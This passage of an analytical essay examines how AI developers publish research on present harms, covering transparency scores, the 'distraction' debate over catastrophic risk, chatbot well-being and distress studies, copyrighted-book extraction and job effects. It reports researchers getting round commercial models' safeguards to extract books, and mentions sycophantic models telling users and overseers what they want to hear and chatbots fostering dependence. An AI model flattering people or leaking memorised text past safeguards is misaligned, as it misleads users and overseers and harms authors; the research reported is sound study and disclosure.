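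They scored these sources on seven social impacts: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental effects, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who prepare data and moderate content. A source received 0 if it reported nothing on an impact, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with too little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test. For environmental effects and financial costs, facts about the hardware could also earn a point. Sixteen volunteers did the scoring. When two scored the same item independently, they gave the same score 85 percent of the time.

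Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. Among the best-known companies, Google averaged 1.30 in its release reports, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51, while xAI scored zero on everything. Sensitive content was the best-covered impact, but half the release reports contained nothing on it. Two thirds contained nothing on bias, and 83 percent nothing on privacy. Only 15 of the 186 release reports (8 percent) mentioned the labour of data workers and moderators.

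The two averages aren't directly comparable, because a release report received a zero for every impact it left out, while an outside study received scores only for the impacts it covered. Nobody marked down a university study of bias for ignoring carbon emissions. It is possible to estimate what the developers would have scored under the outsiders' rule. The 186 release reports had 1,302 scores in all, seven for each report, and 873 of them were zeros. From the averages that Reuel and colleagues give for each type of organisation, the overall average at release comes to about 0.56. (The published 0.77 seems to include reports that developers issued later.) The 429 scores above zero must therefore add up to about 730 points:

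1,302 × 0.56 ≈ 730, and 730 ÷ 429 ≈ 1.7

When developers reported something at release, they averaged about 1.7. This is still well below 2.64, but the gap is only half as large as the gap between the published averages.

Some of the remaining gap probably comes from comparing different kinds of document. Reuel and colleagues included outside papers only if they were peer-reviewed, and such papers nearly always explain their methods, which earned them a score of 3. On financial costs, where outsiders had little information, outside sources mostly scored 1 and were no more detailed than the developers' reports. The search found no outside evaluations of data and moderation labour, so the data can show the developers' disadvantage for only six of the seven impacts, although the paper describes it as holding for all of them.

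The 873 zeros are better evidence of a gap than the difference between the averages. Someone deciding whether to use a new model would usually have found nothing in its release report about a given social impact. Outsiders can fill in some of the missing information by testing a public model for bias or hate speech, but they can't work out how much electricity training used or what moderators earn unless the developer discloses the underlying facts.

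Reuel and colleagues also found that reporting on environmental impact had fallen. The average score was 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022, 0.5 a year later and 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. They date the significant decline to after the third quarter of 2023, although most of the fall in these averages came earlier, when the sample had only a few models per quarter. The average can also change because the organisations releasing models differ from quarter to quarter. Following one company avoids that problem. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early language models but mentioned them only vaguely in its most recent release.

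A general decline is harder to establish. The average across all seven impacts fell to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 0.66 in the third, its highest level since early 2024. Reporting on bias, sensitive content and privacy improved, but reporting on the environment got slightly worse and no report covered moderation labour. Only 11 models came out in the third quarter, so a few thorough reports could explain much of the recovery.

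Developers sometimes publish evaluations after releasing a model, and these tend to be more thorough. For example, OpenAI published its fairness results for GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after the model. Late results help researchers, but by then many customers have already chosen a model.

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people in the field. One interviewee at a for-profit company said that evaluations are often run only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics or are required by regulators. Five of the ten worked at for-profit companies, and the researchers found the interviewees through their own contacts, so the interviews can't show how common this view is.

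The study also covers only social impacts. Reuel and colleagues excluded joint evaluations with outside testers on subjects such as biosecurity, so a company with a low score might have published extensively on catastrophic risks.

### Transparency scores and model documents

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked whether 13 companies disclosed 100 kinds of information about their main models. The average score was about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed especially little about how people use their models and the effects of that use. Most published some evaluation of risks, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat it.

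Some companies stopped publishing things they had disclosed earlier, but the fall from 58 to 41 doesn't show that every company became more secretive, because the index also changed. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the 100 items and added companies they hadn't scored before. They also had to gather the information themselves for six companies, whereas in 2024 every company in the index had submitted a report.

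The choice of items also limits what the index can show about hazards. A company gets a point for publishing an assessment of its model's benefits in use. The index has no matching item for harm to ordinary users after release, although companies can earn points for disclosing security incidents and misuse. A company that followed its users for a year and published evidence of dependence might earn no points for it.

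Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, checked which standard tests developers had reported for seven leading models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have since replaced these. Nearly all the companies reported results on common tests of ability. On nine tests of safety and responsibility, which covered subjects such as bias, security and manipulation, most entries were blank, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two. Stanford HAI says the companies test for these things internally but rarely publish results that outsiders can compare. A company that used its own, better test of bias instead of the standard one would also get a blank.

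Documents for image and video generators have similar gaps. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) audited the public documents of 14 widely used generators for discussion of the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Among those with a model or system card, only OpenAI's Sora models had dedicated sections on child safety and abuse material. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no card. As the paper notes, these companies may still have safeguards they haven't described.

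A developer may discuss a hazard in a document without having studied it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) counts safety-related words in the cards of models that anyone can download. The count depended more on the developer than on the model's popularity, and Meta and Google used more such words than the makers of Qwen. But safety sections often consisted of general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", with no account of any test, and a keyword count would not distinguish these warnings from findings.

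The field has also grown since the earlier counts. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that AI conferences accepted 160 safety papers in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025, slightly more than the 1,213 on AI ethics. These figures cover researchers everywhere, not only those at developers, but they show that the data from Strauss and colleagues, which end in March 2025, miss much of the recent work. Growth may not have been equal across subjects. At the four machine-learning conferences that publish most safety research, only 30 of the 3,307 papers on safety and ethics focused on race.

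Several of these studies suggest that there is little public reporting on how AI affects people once it is in use, but the studies are less independent than they look. Strauss and colleagues reused some of the data that Delaney and colleagues collected. Reuel and colleagues chose some of their models from the transparency index, and Kevin Klyman worked on both projects. A mistake in one dataset could therefore carry over into another.

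### What a count of publications can't show

A count of zero papers on a hazard can mean that a result was suppressed, a study was discouraged or nobody asked the question. But a company can also have innocent reasons not to publish safety work. Delaney and colleagues point out that the results might help competitors or foreign governments, and that researchers might not want to spend time writing a paper.

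Research inside companies can show some of what the counts miss. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews about five years of studies of how people in industry try to make AI systems responsible, and finds both progress and persistent difficulties. Five of its nine authors worked at Microsoft, which probably gave them both a good understanding of such work and an interest in how the industry looks. Such research can show that a company does more than it publishes, but it depends on what employees are willing and allowed to say.

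Publication counts are also a poor measure of spending. Suppose a company publishes 20 alignment papers, each the work of two people for three months, and one study of dependence that occupies ten people for a year. The count is 20 to 1, but each subject took 120 months of work. Counts can also exaggerate spending on a subject, since a company might publish several short papers on bias while spending nearly all its safety budget on something else. Computing costs make the counts even less reliable, because one experiment on a large model may cost more than dozens of surveys.

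A small number of papers also doesn't show that more are needed. Six good studies could settle a question that a hundred short laboratory experiments would leave open. The companies have published only two papers on copyright, but that may not be a serious gap, because courts will decide much of what matters there and can order companies to hand over their training records. The six papers on behaviour are more worrying if none of them followed users for long enough to detect dependence, and finding that out requires reading them.

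### What a better measure would need

A better measure would start from a list of specific questions, fixed before anyone looked at the research. Regulators, courts, campaigners and users could supply the questions and the date each was first asked. A question such as "Does daily use of a companion chatbot make teenagers lonelier after six months?" is much easier to check than a category such as "behavioural". Questions from outsiders would also fit the definition of undone science.

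Researchers would then look for answers in papers, system cards, company blogs and later reports, and record whether each study could have detected the harm. A survey of 50 adults after one day would not count as an answer to the question about teenagers. Two people should judge each study independently and treat missing evidence the same way for developers and outsiders.

Some of the groundwork exists. By June 2026, *Evaluation Cards* (2026) had collected 101,955 reported test results on 5,816 models, which should make published tests much easier to find. The collection favours English-language tests and the largest models, and because it consists of benchmark results, a long study of users would be hard to include. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) starts from products, so it is closer to what people encounter. It documents 30 widely used AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks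 with some independence, and includes information on how each was evaluated and made safe.

The measure would also have to account for how many people face each hazard and how badly it hurts them. Incident reports are one possible guide. Stanford HAI cites a public database that recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. But that database favours events the English-language press has noticed. It is likely to include a fake video of a celebrity, but probably not a slow increase in loneliness across a million users.

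Only the developers could supply a record of which hazard studies employees proposed, which ones managers approved, changed or stopped, and how much staff time and computing power each received. The transparency index already includes a question about how companies divide computing power among teams, but not among hazards. For many purposes, the record could stay confidential as long as an auditor could see it. If employees had proposed 40 studies of users' well-being and the company had approved 25 and published 10, an auditor would learn more about the company's choices from those three numbers than from a count of the 10 papers.

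## Whether work on catastrophic risks crowds out present harms to users

A popular explanation for the scarcity of published research on how AI affects its users is that the developers' safety researchers are busy with catastrophic risks. The argument usually goes like this:

1. Attention, staff and money for studying AI hazards are limited.
2. Developers spend much of what there is on catastrophic risks.
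3. Those risks are speculative, and warning about them flatters the product by making it sound powerful.
4. So present harms, which are real and better documented, go unstudied.

The argument also depends on the rarely stated premise that the staff and money devoted to catastrophic risks would otherwise go to addressing present harms.

### Who makes the charge

Strauss and colleagues blame both commerce and "x-risk" ideology. X-risk is short for existential risk, the possibility of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. They trace alignment research and model testing to a philosophy concerned with unlikely but potentially catastrophic futures. On this view, the danger lies in the model itself, which might act on its own, so researchers examine the model and pay less attention to the product built around it or the person using it. They say OpenAI's early work included evaluating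 problems after release, but the company later shifted toward existential risks and profitable applications. They add that companies' reports of harm are almost entirely about malicious users and ignore ordinary commercial uses that may do as much damage.

Researchers in AI ethics had made the charge earlier. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) calls it the Distraction Argument. As the paper summarises it, a focus on unlikely disasters diverts talent, funding and attention from harms that fall mostly on marginalised communities, who must wait for fairness until someone has dealt with the speculative dangers. The paper cites, among other texts, a Wired article by Timnit Gebru, formerly of Google. In 2023 Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case in Scientific American, and a Nature editorial urged people to "[s]top talking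 about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial).

Industry executives have used the argument too. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out nearer problems. Yet *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Meta's internal rules for its chatbots allowed "romantic or sensual" interactions with children. A company can evidently play down existential risk and still handle present harms badly, so commercial interests may be enough to explain much of the neglect.

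Experts disagree about how speculative the catastrophic risks are. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, challenges two 2025 publications that predicted superintelligent AI would almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. In a survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated. Since those figures add up to 120 percent, at least a fifth of the experts presumably thought the risks were overstated but still believed researchers should be concerned about them.

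The claim that companies focus on catastrophic risks because these make their models sound powerful is plausible, but it explains what companies say in public better than what they study. A test showing that a model can help make a weapon also invites regulation and may delay the model's release.

### Where the resources would otherwise go

Suppose a developer has 80 researchers working on catastrophic risks and 20 on present harms, and then hires another 50 for catastrophic risks. The share working on present harms falls from 20 percent to 13 percent, but the number stays at 20. Whether the new hires crowded anything out depends on what the company would have done with the 50 salaries. They did if it would have hired some people to study dependence, but not if it would have put the money into its next model. In Gan's model, computing power also goes to building stronger models and serving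 paying customers. Those uses probably compete with a study of dependence more than the biological weapons team does.

Some defenders of work on catastrophic risks deny that it conflicts much with work on present harms. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* states this view in its title. A study of sycophancy, for example, could help with both. A chatbot that agrees too readily may strengthen a user's delusion today, and a more capable model with the same tendency might tell its overseers what they want to hear.

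AI safety and AI ethics researchers nevertheless divide such subjects between them. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) lists separately the risks that each field studies. Sycophancy came from the safety papers and emotional over-reliance on AI from the ethics papers, although one conversation can involve both. The paper also identifies many shared problems, including unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and the difficulty of explaining what a model is doing.

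A company's definition of safety may influence which harms it studies as much as its budget does. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper, contrasts a definition centred on catastrophes with a broader one that covers any harm from AI systems. Under the narrower definition, a study of loneliness wouldn't be the safety team's job, even if the team had staff to spare.

Another reply is that work on catastrophic risks does take resources but the choice is defensible, because a large enough possible loss can justify attention even at a low probability. The two sides dispute that probability. Many campaigners on catastrophic risks also think developers neglect those risks. Roytburg and Miller note that both communities complain of too little investment, and Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on limiting the damage from a model that works against its developer. Both complaints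 could be correct if developers spend too little on hazards of every kind.

Another difficulty, which Roytburg and Miller call the Scoping Argument, is that engineers find it hard to turn a demand for justice or inclusivity into a change in how they train a model. Even a manager with no interest in human extinction might therefore pass over a study of loneliness, because they want results that engineers can build into the next model.

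### Evidence from surveys, grants and research papers

The most direct test of the distraction claim used members of the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Participants read five news headlines with opening text about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none. They then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, or how large their impact would be.

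The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This was the closest result to a distraction effect, but it narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. No such effect appeared in the third and largest experiment.

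*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites this study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The study supports a narrower conclusion, because participants could rate every risk as highly as they liked, whereas a manager who puts an engineer on one project has to take her off another. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

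Campaigners on catastrophic risks may have a reason to publicise present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public engagement. They found that people become more concerned about AI when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

Foundation grants from 2023 also give no sign that critics of present harms lost funding. That August, a few months after extinction risk became front-page news, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant had been $0.57 million over five years, so the annual amount roughly quadrupled. But a few grants are weak evidence about the whole field, and foundations don't decide how developers use their own staff.

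Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Using keywords, they classified 2,874 as purely on safety, 2,959 as purely on ethics and 609 as on both. Safety research had not displaced ethics research at these conferences, though the totals can't show whether ethics research would otherwise have grown faster. Their safety category also includes technical work on robustness that has little to do with extinction.

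Roytburg and Miller also report that 83.1 percent of collaborations stay within one field. The figure is 73.5 percent for safety researchers alone and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers alone. These three percentages are exactly consistent if everyone belongs to one field or the other. But they classed 51 percent of authors with at least two papers as mixed. They seem to have either left those people out of the calculation or assigned them to one field, so the fields may be less separate than the 83.1 percent figure suggests.

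Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score the content of 3,555 papers. They classed 95.4 percent as disengaged from the other field and only 32 papers as rejecting the other field's approach outright. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but their measure also includes any paper that had no reason to discuss those tensions, just as a cardiology paper may have no reason to discuss cancer.

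Even if the fields were completely separate, that wouldn't show that one was taking resources from the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention that the two communities have different sources of funding, which would make direct competition less likely. But inside a developer, both kinds of work depend on the same managers and budget, so crowding out is most plausible there, where the least public evidence is available.

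### OpenAI's research with MIT

Some developers have published research on harm to users. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released two linked studies of loneliness and dependence among ChatGPT users.

OpenAI's *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used 25 automated classifiers to analyse more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. The classifiers prompt a language model with questions such as whether the chatbot called the user by a pet name. The study compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. It also collected 4,076 survey responses.

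Most people rarely showed signs of emotional engagement. Even among about 6,000 power users who mainly spoke English, the signs were concentrated in a small group, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would hide this group almost completely. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot had caused the attachment, because they knew too little about the rest of these people's lives.

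The second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised trial. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They assigned each person to a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice).

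People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less, even allowing for how each person had started. But participants chose how long to talk, so the extra time may not have caused the difference. Someone going through a divorce might both talk to ChatGPT for longer and become lonelier. Random assignment does support conclusions about the type of chatbot, and those results were mildly reassuring. At equal usage, people using either voice version were less lonely and less dependent than people using text, though these advantages faded with longer daily use.

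On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that the season or the holidays could explain both changes, because the trial had no group without a chatbot.

Use in the trial was also quite light, averaging 5.3 minutes a day. Even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, so the trial can't show what happens to someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every night. Of the 2,539 people recruited, only 981 completed the study. If those who felt worse were more likely to drop out, the results would look too favourable. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's joint announcement, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), adds that both studies excluded people who said they were under 18 and covered only conversations in English.

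OpenAI began this work fairly early, with a first sample of conversations from October and November 2024. Knox and colleagues cite press reports from 2024 and 2025 of suicides allegedly caused in part by intense relationships with AI companions. The research therefore started about when public concern was growing, and probably before most of the pressure on OpenAI itself.

Both studies came out right at the end of the period that Strauss and colleagues covered. The keyword search Strauss and colleagues used would have missed both studies anyway, because none of the search's terms for behaviour appear in their titles or abstracts.

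### OpenAI's figures on mental distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on October 27, 2025, estimates the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress each week. It also reports how often two versions of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in difficult test conversations. The table converts the weekly shares into numbers of people, using the figure of 800 million weekly users from Zeff's *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025).

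| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Acceptable answers, earlier GPT-5 | Acceptable answers, updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

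Only OpenAI could have produced the weekly figures, and they do not make its product look good. But they are uncertain, because even a low error rate can greatly distort an estimate of a rare condition. If the detection system wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 healthy users, those errors alone would amount to 0.05 percent of users, or about 400,000 people, which is most of the reported figure for psychosis and mania. The system may also miss people in distress. OpenAI acknowledges both kinds of error and says its estimates may change materially.

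The figures count people who showed signs of distress, not people whom ChatGPT harmed. Someone may turn to a chatbot because she is already suicidal, and the conversation may help her, make things worse or have no effect. To find out which, researchers would have to follow such users over time and compare them with similar people who didn't use a chatbot. OpenAI measured whether the model's answers met its own guidelines, which it had reviewed with mental health experts. It estimates that the update reduced bad answers by 65 to 80 percent on this measure, but that isn't evidence about users' health.

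The low scores in the table suggest that OpenAI released the earlier model with serious weaknesses in this area. They don't measure how often it failed in everyday use, because OpenAI deliberately chose conversations that were likely to go wrong. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company said when GPT-5 came out that it was still working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress. OpenAI didn't announce until October that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. Its own research had linked heavy use to dependence seven months earlier, and newspapers had already reported on several deaths. Public pressure may have sped up the decision, though OpenAI doesn't say so.

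### Anthropic's studies of real conversations

Anthropic has mostly studied what people use its model, Claude, for and how the conversations go. In June 2025 it published a study of affective conversations, in which people seek advice, counselling, companionship or romantic role-play for emotional reasons. These made up 2.9 percent of a random sample of nearly 4.5 million conversations. The researchers also measured how users' mood changed during a conversation. This measure could miss dependence, since someone could finish every chat in a better mood and still see less of her friends each month.

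In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined a more worrying possibility, that Claude might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. They searched 1.5 million conversations for what they call disempowerment potential, which is severe when the AI's influence is great enough to fundamentally compromise the user's own judgement. *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, Anthropic's announcement of the study, puts the rate of severe cases at between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 conversations, depending on the kind of influence. That would mean roughly 150 to 1,500 conversations in the sample.

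This rate is per conversation, so it isn't comparable with OpenAI's figures, which are per user per week. If one conversation in 1,000 carried the risk and the cases were spread at random, someone who had 300 conversations in a year would have about a 26 percent chance of at least one. But the cases mostly involve people who repeatedly ask Claude for guidance, so a typical user's risk is probably lower and theirs is higher. The word "potential" matters because the researchers judged what was said in the conversation and generally couldn't see what the person did afterwards.

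Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, two of the paper's four authors, had earlier written about how humanity might gradually lose control of its future to AI. They then helped look for a small-scale version of that problem in ordinary conversations. In this case, interest in a catastrophic risk seems to have contributed to research on a present harm.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (April 2026) drew on a random sample of 1 million conversations. In about 6 percent, people asked what they should do, for instance about a job or a relationship. The researchers examined how the rate of excessive validation or praise varied by topic. Like the two earlier studies, this one came out after chatbots' effects on vulnerable people had become a public issue, although most of the publicity concerned other companies' products.

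OpenAI and Anthropic both publish a good deal on catastrophic risks, and both also produced these studies of users' well-being, so the first kind of work did not rule out the second. Their record on other present harms is weaker. Reuel and colleagues scored both companies' release reports as containing less about social impacts such as bias and privacy than those of Google and Meta.

The companies also chose the questions in nearly all of this research. Anthropic has acknowledged that developers' published analyses "often answer the lab's questions", and in spring 2026 it let three outside institutions design and run their own studies on Claude usage data. They used the same tool, formerly called Clio, that Anthropic's own researchers use. A sociologist could use such access to study something that nobody at the company had thought of, provided the company admitted her to the programme and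 the tool could answer her question.

### Teenagers and the cost of a trial

None of these studies can answer the parents' question of whether months of talking to a companion chatbot make teenagers lonelier. Knox and colleagues cite an estimate that 52 percent of American teenagers used AI companions at least a few times a month in 2025. The trial by Fang and colleagues lasted four weeks and included only adults, most of whom had never used a companion chatbot. The studies of conversations didn't measure users' loneliness over several months.

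Lack of money doesn't explain this gap very well. The 981 participants in the trial received $100 each for completing it, or $98,100 in total. At the same weekly rate, paying 1,000 teenagers for a six-month trial would cost $650,000, plus staff and administration. The trial would also be harder to run, because parents would have to consent and an ethics board might not allow researchers to assign a vulnerable teenager to a companion chatbot. Researchers could instead recruit teenagers who already use one and ask half of them, chosen at random, to use it less.

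Such a trial would need little computing power and would mostly employ psychologists, whom a developer doesn't need for testing whether a model can help make a virus. It would still compete with other safety work for senior managers' attention. But managers might also turn it down because they would rather not know the answer.

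## Questions whose answers could cost a developer money

Some hazards are worth fixing for commercial reasons alone. If a model invents legal cases or leaks customers' data, a developer that finds the cause can sell a better model. But a question is business-threatening if the hazard has no cheap fix and the likely answer would lower revenue, create legal liability or justify a limit on the product. Whether companion chatbots make teenagers lonelier is such a question if the only good remedy is for teenagers to use them less.

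Suppose again that a study costs 1 and has a 30 percent chance of finding harm, but that the fix would lose the company 5 because customers would use the product less. Even if nobody outside the company could learn the result, the study has an expected value of −1 + 0.3 × (−5) = −2.5 if the company makes the fix whenever it finds harm.

Whether a question is financially threatening depends on the company. Evidence that adverts distort a chatbot's advice would cost little to a developer that sells no adverts. Calling a question threatening also means guessing its answer, and the guess may be wrong. It therefore can't show that anyone has avoided the question, which can only be found out by looking at what developers have done with particular questions.

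### How much copyrighted text models memorise

Developers train models on text that includes copyrighted books. They argue that this is fair use, a defence in American law that can cover copying for a new purpose. The argument is weaker if a model contains a nearly complete copy of a book and can output it.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) summarises the copyright rulings up to that point. Two American judgments found that training can be fair use, within limits, and noted that the plaintiffs hadn't shown substantial copying in the models' output. A German court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a music-rights society, and treated both the reproduced text and the memorised version inside the model as copies. OpenAI's appeal was pending. Copyright settlements can be large even when the payment per book is modest. In 2025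 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated books it had downloaded, though that case wasn't about memorisation.

Developers do publish some measurements of memorisation. The usual test takes 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. Ahmed and colleagues note that developers use this method in their release reports. The result is a rate over many passages, which can be low even if the model has memorised some books completely. If a model had memorised 20 books out of 200,000 of equal length, and nothing else, a test on random passages would succeed about once in 10,000 tries, yet 20 authors would have a strong complaint.

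Outsiders have looked at whole books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books and found that one of Meta's, Llama 3.1 70B, had memorised a few almost entirely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Ahmed and colleagues then tried four commercial models, which have safeguards against this. In their best runs they recovered the following shares of the Harry Potter book:

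| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did they have to get round safeguards first? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | Yes, with about 20 times as many attempts as for Claude |

The last column matters because courts consider how easily a user can obtain the text. These are extreme cases. The researchers mainly chose books that Llama was known to have memorised, and even so, most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10 percent or less. They also used different settings for each model, so the table can't be used to rank the models.

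The researchers told the four companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message. After the 90 days, the method still worked on some of the systems. Newer models have since replaced all four systems.

A developer can fairly cheaply add a filter that blocks long quotations. This reduces the copying users see but leaves the memorised text in the model. Under the German court's reasoning, that text would still be an infringing copy, and removing it might require retraining the model.

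Only the developers know which books they used and how many times each appeared. They could test whether a model reproduces each book, and search their logs for ordinary users who received long passages. No leading developer seems to have published such results for a commercial model. A developer's lawyers would probably object to this research, since it would identify possible plaintiffs.

Competitors have done some of the missing research. In 2023 a team largely from Google DeepMind showed that it could extract training text from ChatGPT. The egg and dairy industries once paid for similar research on rivals' products, but in this case the same criticism could be made of Google's own models.

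### Which jobs AI removes

Workers usually can't sue a software company over their employer's decision to buy its product. The threat to developers is political, since clear evidence that AI causes mass job losses could lead to new taxes, restrictions or public hostility. But some customers buy AI to spend less on labour, so the same evidence could help sales.

OpenAI's researchers were early to study how language models could affect work. They co-wrote a well-known paper estimating, according to Brookings' summary, that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of 80 percent of American workers, and more than half of the tasks of 19 percent.

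In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's economic harms. Tom Cunningham, an economist on the team doing this research, had left in September. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, he wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one colleague had also left. OpenAI replied that the team did rigorous work on both the benefits and the possible disruptions of AI. In an internal memo quoted by WIRED, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon wrote that OpenAI shouldn't avoid hard subjects but, as a company that puts AI into the world, was also expected to take responsibility for outcomes.

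Most of the people who complained were anonymous, and they described a general reluctance rather than a particular suppressed result, so it is hard to say whether OpenAI suppressed findings, discouraged studies or simply disagreed with its economists about tone. Cunningham now works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

Four months later OpenAI published a fairly blunt set of numbers. Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, sorted more than 900 American occupations by whether AI can do much of the work, whether the job still needs a person, and whether lower prices would bring enough new demand to keep people employed:

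| Category | Share of jobs | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk of automation soon | 18% | 27 million |
| Will reorganise, possibly with fewer workers | 24% | 36 million |
| Could grow because of AI | 12% | 18 million |
| Less change soon | 46% | 69 million |

The jobs that might shrink outnumber those that might grow by more than three to one. Richmond stresses that the categories "are not job-loss forecasts".

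Much depends on the estimate of demand, which came from asking GPT-5.4, OpenAI's own model, how buyers would respond to a 10 percent fall in price. The answer is an elasticity, *e*, the percentage rise in demand for each 1 percent fall in price. Suppose AI cuts both the labour behind each unit of a service and its price by 10 percent. Employment then becomes:

0.9 × (1 + 0.1*e*)

If *e* is 1.5, employment rises by 3.5 percent. GPT-5.4's lowest estimate, for teachers, was 0.3, which gives a fall of 7.3 percent. An outside study of teachers in Wisconsin, which Richmond cites as broadly consistent, put the figure at 0.72, which gives a fall of 3.5 percent. The model may well be wrong about teachers, but if so, its error makes AI look worse for jobs, and a company trying to hide job losses is unlikely to choose that error.

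OpenAI has kept publishing research on AI and work. In September 2026 it reported on workers who use AI for tasks outside their usual occupation. In October it released data on 165 kinds of work activity across nearly 100 countries, and in November it published a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork on shifting demand for services and larger budgets for AI-related projects. These publications focus more on how work changes than on who loses it. OpenAI's economists concede in *The “How” and “Why”* that a small team inside an AI company can't be "the sole source of truth".

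Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. The company publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, which shows the kinds of work people use Claude for. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) used the index to compare 321 occupations before and after 2023. The two economists, who work for the asset manager Apollo, found that real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent in the occupations that used AI most, with no detectable loss of jobs. For the lowest-paid quarter of workers, it fell by 10.7 percent. AI may not be the cause, because low-paid workers had unusually large pay rises during the labour shortage after the pandemic and some slowdown was likely anyway. Still, outsiders used a developer's own data to reach an unwelcome conclusion.

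Other outside evidence is mixed. Payroll records described by Stanford's Institute for Economic Policy Research show that employment fell among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as customer service, but held steady among their older colleagues. Brookings reports that freelancers in exposed occupations had 2 percent fewer contracts and 5 percent lower earnings after new AI tools arrived in 2022. EconoTimes reports that Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in October 2026.

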